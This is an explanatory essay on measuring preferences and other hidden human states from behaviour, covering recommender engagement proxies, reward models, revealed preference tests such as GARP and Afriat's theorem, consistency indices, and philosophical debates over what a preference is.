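# Measuring preference and other hidden human states from observed behaviour

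## Acts, hidden states and the steps between them

Measuring a preference from behaviour means working out what a person wants, likes or values from what they do. Nobody can observe a preference, a mood or satisfaction directly, so people who study these states infer them from things they can record, such as a purchase, a click or a frown. Economists have done this with shopping for most of a century. Psychologists use tests and questionnaires, and internet companies use logs of what their users tap, watch and ignore.

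Vocabulary varies by field, so some definitions are useful. A *latent state* is a condition of a person, such as a preference or a liking, that others can infer but nobody can observe. An *indicator* is an observed act that an investigator takes as evidence of a latent state. A *construct* is the latent state as a theory or a designer defines it for measurement. For the latent state "enjoyment", one construct is "the enjoyment a viewer would report on a five-point scale just after the video". A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for the state one cares about, especially as a target. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers cannot observe directly and often replace with income. *Engagement* is the technology industry's word for recorded interaction with a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares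 and likes.

Software now does much of this inferring. A recommender system ranks videos, posts or products for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. Training such a system on clicks and views assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this assumption imperfect. A reward model learns to predict human judgments or reactions, and its output then serves as a training target for another system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between its answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward signal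 as "at best a proxy objective".

### From an act to a number

Getting from an act to a number takes five steps:

1. Name the state.
2. Choose the acts that count as evidence of it.
3. Record those acts under categories.
4. Link the records to the state with a model.
5. Use the resulting number to describe, predict or optimise.

Other accounts use fewer steps. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) has three: characterising the concept, choosing a system to represent it, and setting procedures for assigning values. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition, a set of instruments, and the measurements themselves. The five-step version treats the choice of acts and the final use as separate steps because much goes wrong at those two points with behavioural data.

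Suppose a woman on a train opens a short-video app, and a fifteen-second clip of a dog on a skateboard starts by itself and plays to the end. She may have enjoyed it, watched only because it was playing, or been hunting for her ticket with the phone in her lap. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on recommendations for YouTube Shorts, name the same possibilities in *Mend the Measurement Gap* (genuine enjoyment, passive consumption and inattention). All three can leave the same entry in the log. Swiping away early is also ambiguous. A viewer who leaves after four seconds may dislike the clip, may already have got what she wanted from it, or may be looking for something else.

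**Naming the state** comes first, and platforms that seem to be measuring the same state often aren't. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou ask viewers directly whether they are satisfied. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. The woman on the train could answer yes to Kuaishou because the clip was funny and no to Meta because she has no interest in dogs. More viewing data will not settle which question to ask. Bradburn and colleagues add that many everyday concepts, such as welfare and health, have no sharp boundaries, so any precise definition leaves out part of what people mean. "Liking a video" is probably one of these concepts.

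Someone then has to **choose the acts** to record. A click on a page of links at least shows a selection, but it means much less in a feed where videos start by themselves, so designers of such feeds turn to watch time, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) explains. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts acts by how clearly they convey what they purport to measure. It puts watch time, likes and comments at the ambiguous end, along with purchases, because people buy on impulse, and follows, because people follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them. Survey answers and user controls are at the clear end. A designer who chooses watch time has decided in advance not to record when the woman on the train looks away.

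**Recording** turns the chosen act into an entry of a fixed type. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) divides viewing time by the length of the video to get a percentage. In its data, 21% of interactions had no watch time, while some exceeded 100% because users lingered after the video ended. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026), which compares AI agents with people on video apps, then sorts the percentage into bins: up to 10% is a glance, up to 80% is a partial view, and more than 80% is "fully consumed". Watching twelve seconds of the dog clip therefore counts as a partial view, while watching thirteen counts as a full one.

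The definition of a recorded act can also change. Until 31 March 2025, YouTube counted a view of a Short only after someone had watched for some number of seconds. It then began counting a view whenever the video starts or replays. The company kept the old count under the name "engaged views", and creators' earnings stayed tied to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes Shorts View Counts, No Change To Monetization*. The total number of views could therefore rise overnight without any change in how people watched. On a smaller scale, Chang and colleagues had to leave skips out when they compared their new ranking model with the one already in production, because the two systems defined a skip differently.

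A badly chosen category can cost people money. Jacobs and Wallach describe a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system measured a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window starting on the date of the claim. Someone who received a £1,000 salary on 30 March and the next £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose support as a result. Both payments were real and correctly logged, so the error came from the choice of window, which was fixed in advance.

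**Linking the records to the state** requires what Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement model, a statistical model that connects the unobservable construct to observable data. The crudest model treats the two as equal, for example by taking a person's income as their socioeconomic status. Status might instead rise more slowly than income, or income might equal status plus random noise. A platform that ranks videos by watch time and calls the result "what users like" has assumed that watch time equals liking, even if nobody wrote that assumption down. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) makes the same point about employers who use past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. Treating salary as equal to quality carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the quality score.

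A more careful model gives each explanation of the act a probability. Take some invented figures: the dog clip plays to the end 90% of the time when the viewer enjoys it, 60% of the time when she watches passively, and 50% of the time when she is not looking. An analyst who begins by assuming that the three states are equally common gets, by Bayes' rule, a probability of enjoyment after a completed view of

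0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 45%.

Another analyst assumes that viewers enjoy 60% of clips and splits the rest evenly between passivity and inattention. The same completed view now gives

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 71%.

The conclusion therefore changes from "she probably did not enjoy it" to "she probably did", although the act is the same. A bigger log would help analysts choose between the starting assumptions only if they already knew the figures 90, 60 and 50, which also describe states that nobody has recorded.

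The last step is to **use the number**. A description, such as "viewers finished 70% of dog clips", can be accurate even if we know nothing about enjoyment. To predict that a viewer will finish the next clip, we only need her habits to stay the same. Optimising is more demanding, because once the platform arranges her feed to raise the number, any gap between the number and her liking starts to determine what she sees. Goodhart's law then applies: a measure tends to stop being a good one once someone makes it a target. Bradburn and colleagues note that the purpose of a measurement may also affect the earlier steps, including how people define the concept, represent it and assign the values.

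### One log, two conclusions

After the dog video, the app plays a three-minute film about how engineers built a bridge. The woman leaves it after one minute. Her log now has two entries, and two analysts, Ines and Tom, use them to work out which kind of video she likes better.

| | Dog clip | Bridge film |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time watched (Ines's score) | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
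| Share watched (Tom's score) | 100% | 33% |

Ines measures liking by time watched and concludes that the woman prefers bridge videos to dog videos by four to one. Tom measures it by the share of each video watched and concludes that she prefers dog videos by three to one. Both want to measure liking, both use watching as the evidence, and their arithmetic is correct. Yet a feed run by Ines would show her engineering films, while one run by Tom would show her skateboarding dogs.

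Ines's score favours long videos because a fifteen-second clip can't be watched for more than fifteen seconds unless it replays, while Tom's favours short ones because they are easier to finish. Chang and colleagues report both distortions as practical problems in ranking, and they built a model meant to separate enjoyment from the effects of a video's length. Correcting for length would reduce the disagreement between Ines and Tom, but neither of them would learn about the ticket from it.

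### Why not ask?

Platforms can also ask viewers directly, but questions interrupt people, so platforms ask rarely and users mostly ignore them. Li and colleagues report that at Kuaishou a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, or less than one response for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou also shows the survey only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video, so someone who leaves a one-minute clip after three seconds is never asked why.

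People also slant their answers, sometimes for an audience and sometimes for themselves. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a host talking at length about music to a guest, who then opens the host's Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. The host's talk is a *stated preference*, one that a person reports when asked. The listening record is a *revealed preference*, one that an observer infers from choices. Economists have valued revealed preferences highly since Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on them. People misreport even plain facts about themselves. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating sites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Bradburn and colleagues point out a further difficulty with feelings, which is that nobody can directly check whether two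 people who both answer "four out of five" are using the same scale.

Studies that compare what people report with what they do have found partial agreement. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests and clicks of 698 users of a personalised news service. The category a user clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, against 55% to 62% when the stated interests were randomly reshuffled. The overlap between all the categories users named and those they mostly clicked was small, averaging 0.23 on an index where 1 means identical lists, against 0.14 to 0.16 by chance. The stated interests were therefore informative, but less so than the 77% suggests. In Meta's comparison, viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos its earlier rules of thumb had picked out as matching their interests actually did. Low agreement in either comparison does not show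 whether the acts or the answers misrepresent people's interests.

The economist Timur Kuran gave the standard reason for caution about trusting acts over words in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990). He argues that the claim that actions reveal preferences has two meanings. One is that someone who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not, which is a truism. The other is that he must want a change of government, which is false because he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. In a later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran calls the preference a person conveys to others the *public preference*, and the one he would express without social pressure the *private preference*. Choosing to convey something other than the private preference is *preference falsification*. Politeness and fear can therefore influence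 an act in front of an audience just as they can influence an answer to an interviewer. The woman on the train has practically no audience, but the two meanings still apply to her. We know that she let the clip run rather than swipe, but we would be inferring that she likes dogs.

Audiences distort some acts more than others, and one large test found little effect. In June 2024 the social network X hid from other users who had liked a post. One of its engineers had explained that many people felt discouraged from liking "edgy" content in public (Social Media Today, 2024). If so, likes for embarrassing posts should have gone up. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) followed 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They compared politicians, political influencers,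 listed extremists and OnlyFans performers with actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, and likes with reposts, which stayed public. Neither comparison showed a detectable rise. However, posters could still see who had liked their posts, and liking a post demands far less of a person than staying home during a riot. In a separate survey of 203 users, some said they would be modestly more willing to like risky posts in private. Chuai and colleagues suspect a gap between what people intend and what they do.

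## Revealed preference, from purchases to a utility function

An observer can learn more from a purchase than from a video view, because a purchase comes with prices. If we know what a shopper paid and what other goods cost that day, we can work out which other baskets she could have afforded but did not buy. Economists built the theory of revealed preference on these comparisons. With enough comparisons, they can test whether a person shops as if she had a stable ranking of every possible basket. If she does, they can write down a *utility function*, a formula that gives higher scores to baskets higher in the ranking.

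### Samuelson's objection to utility

Early economists thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction in the buyer's mind, and many assumed it came in measurable units. By the 1930s most had given up the units and instead explained demand by the rate at which a consumer would swap one good for another and feel no worse off. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Samuelson argued that this version had the same weakness, and he saw "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work. He argued that nobody knows by introspection how those rates behave, and that economists believed in them mainly because they led to plausible demand curves.

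Samuelson proposed starting instead from what people buy at given prices and incomes. Stanley Wong quotes Samuelson's claim that a few postulates about purchases were enough for a theory that "included all the elements of the previous analysis". Later economists made the most use of one of these postulates, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*.

A bundle is a list of quantities. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, x is *revealed preferred* to y. If y costs strictly less, x is *strictly* revealed preferred to y. A shopper satisfies the weak axiom if no two different bundles are each revealed preferred to the other.

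Two shoppers, Ana and Ben, each make two trips to a fruit stall. On the first trip, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. On the second, the prices are swapped.

| | First trip (apples 1, pears 2) | Second trip (apples 2, pears 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple and 2 pears | costs 5 | costs 4 |
| 2 apples and 1 pear | costs 4 | costs 5 |

Ana buys one apple and two pears on the first trip, and two apples and one pear on the second. Each time she pays 5 for her bundle when the other would have cost 4, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom. For the same 5, she could have bought the other bundle plus a third apple on the first trip, and her earlier bundle plus a third pear on the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can give each purchase the highest utility among the bundles she could afford on that trip.

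Ben swaps the bundles. He buys two apples and one pear on the first trip and one apple and two pears on the second, paying 4 on each. Each time, the other bundle would have cost him 5, which is more than he spent, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and there is no conflict.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, and some conflicts only appear with three. Suppose a shopper buys two pieces of fruit a week from a stall that also sells plums:

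| Prices of apple, pear, plum | Apple and plum | Apple and pear | Pear and plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 1, 2, 3 | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| Week 2: 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| Week 3: 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

No two of these weeks contradict each other, but across all of them she has put apple and plum above apple and pear, apple and pear above pear and plum, and pear and plum above apple and plum. No ranking can contain such a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled these cycles out with the strong axiom, under which no chain of revealed preferences between different bundles may lead back to its start (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*).

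The strong axiom is a little too strict. If apples and pears both cost 1, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears on Monday and two apples and one pear on Tuesday, she violates the axiom, although the obvious explanation is that she likes the two bundles equally. In 1982 Hal Varian introduced a version that allows for ties, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A shopper satisfies GARP if no chain of revealed preferences leads from a bundle back to itself with at least one strict link. The shopper in this example satisfies GARP, but Ana and the plum buyer still violate it.

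### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see why anyone who maximises utility must satisfy GARP. Each link in a chain means that the utility of one bundle is at least as high as that of the next, and a strict link means that it is higher. A chain that returned to its start with a strict link in it would make a bundle's utility higher than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: whenever a finite list of purchases contains no such chain, a utility function exists that explains all of them. In the version given by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

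1. Some preference ranking explains every purchase, and for any bundle there is always another, as close to it as you like, that ranks higher.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. For each purchase t there are a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

   uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains every purchase.

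Here xₜ is the bundle bought on occasion t, pₜ is the list of prices on that occasion, and pₜ·xₛ is what bundle xₛ would have cost at those prices. uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is roughly how much utility an extra unit of money would have added. "Concave" means, roughly, that further units add no more utility than earlier ones. The first statement needs its condition because a shopper indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradiction.

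The third statement turns the search for a utility function into a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Given numbers that satisfy them, Afriat's utility function is

U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ).

If the shopper could have afforded a bundle x on occasion t, it cost no more than xₜ, so the term in brackets is zero or negative and U(x) is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) is exactly uₜ. U therefore fits her choices, since nothing she could have afforded scores higher than what she bought.

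For Ana, the other bundle would have saved 1 on each trip. The inequalities are therefore u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers must be positive. For Ben the other bundle would have cost 1 more, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies them, and the formula becomes

U = the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears), minus 4.

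Both of Ben's purchases score 0 on this function, and everything else he could have bought for 4 scores 0 or less.

Revealed preference began as an attempt to do without utility and ended with a method for constructing a utility function. The function summarises consistent purchases, and whether it also describes something in the shopper's mind is a separate question. Many other functions can fit the same purchases. Ben's fit equally well with a simpler one, the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. The two functions rank some bundles he never faced differently. Afriat's puts four apples and no pears above one of each, while the product puts one of each higher. Ben's purchases don't even settle the ranking of the two bundles he did buy. If we set u₂ to 0.5 instead of 0, the inequalities still hold, and the new function puts his second purchase above his first.

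The scores are also *ordinal*, meaning that only their order matters. Squaring the product of apples and pears would change nearly every score without changing any choice. We therefore can't tell from Ben's fruit purchases how much he prefers one bundle to another.

The purchases can narrow the possibilities. Suppose that both fruits now cost 1 and Ben spends all of the 3 he has. If he bought more than two apples, he would be turning down his bundle from the first trip, which he can afford again, for one that would have been cheaper on that trip. That would violate GARP. Buying fewer than one apple would create the same conflict with the second trip. So if he stays consistent, he will buy between one and two apples, whichever utility function we favour. Crawford and De Rock explain how economists use this kind of reasoning to bound preferences and future demand. The bounds can be wide when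 purchases are few, and they tighten as more are observed.

### How inconsistent is a shopper?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real shoppers often fail it, sometimes by pennies. The usual measure of how badly they fail is the *critical cost efficiency index*, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than e times what the shopper paid for x. Lowering e drops comparisons where the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. The index is the highest e at which no conflicts remain (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

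Each time, Ana paid 5 for one bundle when the other cost 4. With e = 0.9, we count a rejected bundle only if it cost at most 4.5, so both comparisons still count and her choices contradict each other. The same is true for any e above 0.8. At e = 0.8 the threshold is exactly 4, so each bundle is weakly revealed preferred to the other, but neither is strictly preferred. GARP allows such ties, so Ana's index is 0.8, while Ben's is 1.

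Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, describes the shortfall as income the consumer "wastes", which in Ana's case would be up to a fifth. This is waste in a narrow sense, because GARP does not require anyone to buy goods when they are cheapest, as *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out. Someone who buys most of her food during a festival, when prices are high, can still score 1. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another reading, that the shortfall reflects a limited ability to tell similar bundles apart.

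A single number also hides much of a shopping history. Breaking any one of a conflict's links removes the conflict, so the index depends on the link that is easiest to break. If apples had cost 1.70 and pears 1.60 on Ana's second trip, her purchase would still have cost 5, but the bundle she rejected would have cost 4.90. Her index would rise to 0.98, although her first trip looks just as wasteful as before. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can even equal 1 when GARP fails. This happens if one of the links is an exact tie in cost, because any e below 1, however close to 1, breaks that link.

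Other indices measure the same conflict differently. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases consistent with one another, which for Ana is one out of two. The money pump index measures how much money a trader could make from her inconsistency. The trader buys two apples and a pear for 4 at the first trip's prices, and one apple and two pears for 4 at the second trip's prices. He sells her each bundle for 5 when she wants it, making 2 on sales of 10, or 20%.

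Varian tried his measures on 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP. Eight of them had an efficiency index of 0.91 or more, and the ninth scored 0.81, about the same as Ana. Varian took this as evidence for the standard model of the consumer.

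### Tests on households

The best-known large test is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. Participants knew that only one account would pay out, and that a random draw would select it with equal odds. The exchange rate between the accounts varied. One choice might offer 80 points in the first account, 40 in the second, or any mix on the straight line between those two options. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

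The average efficiency index was 0.881, so on average the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12% to remove a participant's conflicts. In an earlier laboratory version, students and staff at Berkeley made 50 choices each and averaged 0.954. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes.

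The result that drew most interest linked consistency to wealth. Among 517 households, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index of the person who managed the money was associated with about 18% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding further controls, including past income, hardly changed the estimate. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions, but this association cannot show that consistency makes people richer.

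They also point out that consistency is not enough for a good decision. Someone who always puts everything in the first account scores a perfect 1, because her choices maximise the points in that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the first is more expensive, she gets fewer points than the second would give her at the same odds. To catch this, the researchers paired each choice with its mirror image, in which the accounts and their prices were swapped, and tested all 50 together. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A good part of the apparent consistency was therefore consistency with preferences that are hard to defend in this setting.

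If the index measures a general ability, people who score well in an experiment should also score well in a shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers of a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. The study used two years of purchase records for 1,055 people who had bought meat and vegetables every month. The same people made 22 choices between two accounts, much like the Dutch ones. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in the two settings were essentially uncorrelated. Three other indices gave the same result.

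The tasks had something in common. In a second experiment, 302 other customers also divided money with a stranger and chose between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on the risk task correlated at 0.41 with the sharing task and at 0.31 with the food task. Supermarket scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one.

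The records probably explain some of the weakness in the supermarket figures. Chen and colleagues calculate the price of "meat" by dividing the month's spending at shelf prices by the kilograms bought. A customer who switches from a cheap cut to an expensive one therefore seems to face a rise in the price of meat, even if no shelf price has changed. The chain's records also leave out anything she bought elsewhere. Such noise lowers correlations, so the near-zero result does not prove that the two kinds of consistency are unrelated, but it still makes the Dutch index harder to accept as a measure of how well people decide in general.

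### Passing by chance

A high consistency score means little if almost anyone would get one. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) gave economists the standard check. It simulates shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line, and the share who fail the test is the test's power.

We can do this by hand for the fruit stall. Give a random shopper 5 to spend on each trip and let her buy fractions of fruit. On the first trip she can buy anything from five apples to two and a half pears. Her choice can conflict with the second trip only if it falls in the part of the line that she could also afford at the second trip's prices, which means at most five-thirds of an apple. That is a third of the line. The same is true of the second trip, and she fails only if both choices land in those thirds:

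1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

A shopper with no preferences therefore passes eight times out of nine. Ben's perfect score is very weak evidence that he has preferences, while Ana's failure is more informative because the test is hard to fail.

The test gets harder to pass with more shopping trips and easier with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and prices that vary enough between goods, the share of random behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires at least one link in the chain to run from an occasion when prices, averaged over all the goods, were higher to one when they were lower. The second bundle can have been affordable on the first occasion only if it was weighted heavily towards the few goods that were relatively cheap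 then. A random shopper who spreads her money over dozens of goods will rarely buy such a bundle, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely comes up nearly all heads.

Crawford and Tian simulated shoppers who choose at random, matching the spread of prices to grocery records from 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases, over 90% of these shoppers pass the test once there are nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, 95% pass once there are twenty goods. An ordinary supermarket sells thousands of items, so almost everyone would pass a test that treated each item as a separate good.

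Researchers can regain statistical power by making stronger assumptions, for example that goods fall into groups and that each group adds its own value to the total, whatever is in the others. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random shoppers pass plain GARP, but only 0.5% pass the stricter test if the goods form six groups of four. However, a real shopper who fails the stricter test may have stable preferences and just like milk more when she has coffee. Chen and colleagues kept their test demanding by reducing food to two goods, meat and vegetables, but this also meant that a switch to a different cut of meat counted as a change in the price of meat.

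Their test had plenty of power by Bronars's standard. Only 6.2% of simulated random shoppers scored above 0.9 on the supermarket budgets, and only 1.5% did in the experiment. But a uniformly random shopper is a weak benchmark, since she may spend nearly everything on meat one month and almost nothing on it the next, which few households do. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly and test whether her choices are consistent enough to reject that assumption. They shuffle a person's own choices across her budgets, which keeps her general habits but removes the connection between what she bought and that month's prices.

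When Chen and colleagues applied this method at the usual 5% significance level, 77% of participants counted as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment but only 23% did in the supermarket, although the average efficiency index was about 0.94 in both. Most of these shoppers could therefore have got their high supermarket scores from steady habits, on budgets where such habits rarely cause a conflict, without a ranking that responds to prices.

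### Orderly demand from random buyers

Gary Becker considered random shoppers well before Bronars. His 1962 article, "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory", showed that many people choosing at random can together produce the kind of demand that economists attribute to rational consumers. When the price of a good rises, the set of affordable bundles shifts away from it, so random choices from that set contain less of it on average. Sundstrom (2014) explains that this holds even if the buyers receive enough extra money to offset the price rise.

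Peck (2006) gives the algebra. Suppose each buyer has income I and spends a random share of it on apples, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely. The average share is one half, so the average purchase is

apples = I / (2 × price of apples), pears = I / (2 × price of pears).

If a large crowd of such buyers each had 4 to spend at the fruit stall, they would buy an average of two apples and one pear on the first trip and one apple and two pears on the second, the same as Ben. Their average purchases satisfy the weak axiom at any prices and match the demand of one person who maximises apples times pears, although nobody in the crowd is maximising anything.

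According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not completely removed rationality, since his buyers still take market prices as given. This objection matters for whether economics can explain markets without assuming rational people. It helps much less with measuring preferences, because an analyst who saw only the averages would still assign Ben's utility function to a crowd that has no preferences. Records of individual buyers would help more, but with data from only two trips, eight out of nine members of the crowd would pass GARP.

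## Deciding what counts as a choice

The tests on Ana, Ben and the supermarket customers all depended on knowing what each shopper chose. Ana's choices on her two trips are inconsistent only if two apples and a pear meant the same to her on both days. If she was baking a pear tart on the first day, or thought the pears looked bruised on the second, her purchases may be consistent, but the receipts would not show this. Before we can test choices for consistency, we have to decide how to describe the options and what the person believed about them.

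### Three claims under one name

Economists and philosophers use "revealed preference" for three different claims, and the trouble over descriptions affects some more than others.

Economists don't need a view on what a preference is to pursue the *research programme* that runs from Samuelson through Afriat to the supermarket tests.

The *evidence thesis* holds that economists should test their theories only against choices, not interviews or brain scans. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended it in a 2008 essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics". In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) reply that sciences don't fix in advance what counts as evidence. Physicists once treated the Higgs boson as purely theoretical and later found ways to detect it. Economists may likewise learn to use what people tell them as evidence.

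According to the *identity thesis*, a preference is only a pattern of choice. On this view, "Maya prefers coffee to tea" means only that Maya chooses coffee, or would choose it, when she can have either. The thesis applies only to how economists use "preference" in their work, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her feelings.

If the identity thesis were true, it would support the evidence thesis, because interviews could reveal nothing about preferences beyond what people would choose. But the evidence thesis doesn't support the identity thesis. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists dig up pots and pans but build theories about how people lived. Similarly, an economist who looks only at purchases could be studying something that underlies them.

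The main rival to the identity thesis is *mentalism*, which treats preferences as real states of mind that help cause choices. Some economists resist it because they would rather not depend on psychology. But a mentalist can define a preference as whatever state combines with a person's beliefs to produce her choices, without specifying how the brain does this.

### The argument from belief

Suppose Sam, at a buffet, eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he takes it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make a bad prediction about his next visit. The argument against the identity thesis generalises from cases like this:

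1. If preferences were patterns of choice, a full record of a person's choices would be enough to tell us her preferences.
2. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so people with different preferences can make the same choices.
3. A record of choices alone therefore leaves the preferences open, and the two cannot be the same thing.

Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that, in practice, economists already treat preferences as subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs, even if some economists say otherwise.

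Defenders of the identity thesis reply by changing what goes into the record. The philosopher Christopher Clarke stresses that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so its link to belief need not follow everyday usage. Defenders can then define a preference as choice in particular circumstances, which include the person's beliefs. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) develops a version of this reply that she calls a limited mentalism. On this view, economists should describe Sam's options as he saw them, so that he chose what he took to be avocado cream. They should also include any feature that would change his choice if he believed it was present or absent. The description must therefore mention the wasabi but can omit the colour of the spoon. This requires assumptions about Sam's beliefs, but supposedly none about his motivations.

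One objection is that this gives up much of what made the thesis attractive, since beliefs are no easier to observe than preferences. Another is to Thoma's rule for choosing features. The obvious reason the wasabi matters and the colour of the spoon doesn't is that Sam cares only about the wasabi. If so, an economist who works out which features to include is already studying Sam's preferences.

Thoma could insist that her rule mentions only what Sam would do if his beliefs changed. We could test that by labelling the dish, without asking why he then leaves it alone. That seems a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't help much with measurement, because the record has to include what Sam thought he was eating, and a receipt or a log rarely does.

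### The argument from causality

Economists also use preferences to explain what people do. They might say that Maya ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. Critics argue that the identity thesis makes such explanations empty:

1. Economists cite preferences as causes of choices.
2. Nothing causes itself.
3. If Maya's preference for falafel just is her choosing it, the explanation amounts to "she chose falafel because she chose falafel".

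*A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2019) rejects the view of explanation behind this argument. On a unificationist account, we explain a fact by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many others. Maya's order makes more sense once we know that she had lentil soup on Monday and avoided the steakhouse on Friday, even if we haven't found its cause.

Other defenders want to keep causal explanation, and appeal to the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some change to X, made without disturbing anything else, would change Y. Perhaps one choice can cause another in this sense. Suppose Maya takes coffee over tea in the morning, and in the afternoon picks a coin toss that might win her a coffee over one that might win her a tea. Under standard theory, these choices go together. But if someone jogged Maya's arm in the morning so that she picked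 up the tea, and changed nothing else about her, we would still expect her to choose the coffee gamble in the afternoon, because whatever made her reach for coffee would still be there. To change both choices, we would have to change that underlying cause, which is what a mentalist means by her preference.

A defender can instead say that a preference is a set of links between circumstances and choices, and that the circumstances cause the choices. If the café runs out of falafel, for example, Maya orders something else. This works well for menus and prices but less well for expectations. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes two neighbours who give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony keeps his money because he expects nobody else to contribute, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. We can tell them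 apart by their circumstances only if we count Tony's expectations as one of those circumstances, and expectations are again states that nobody can observe.

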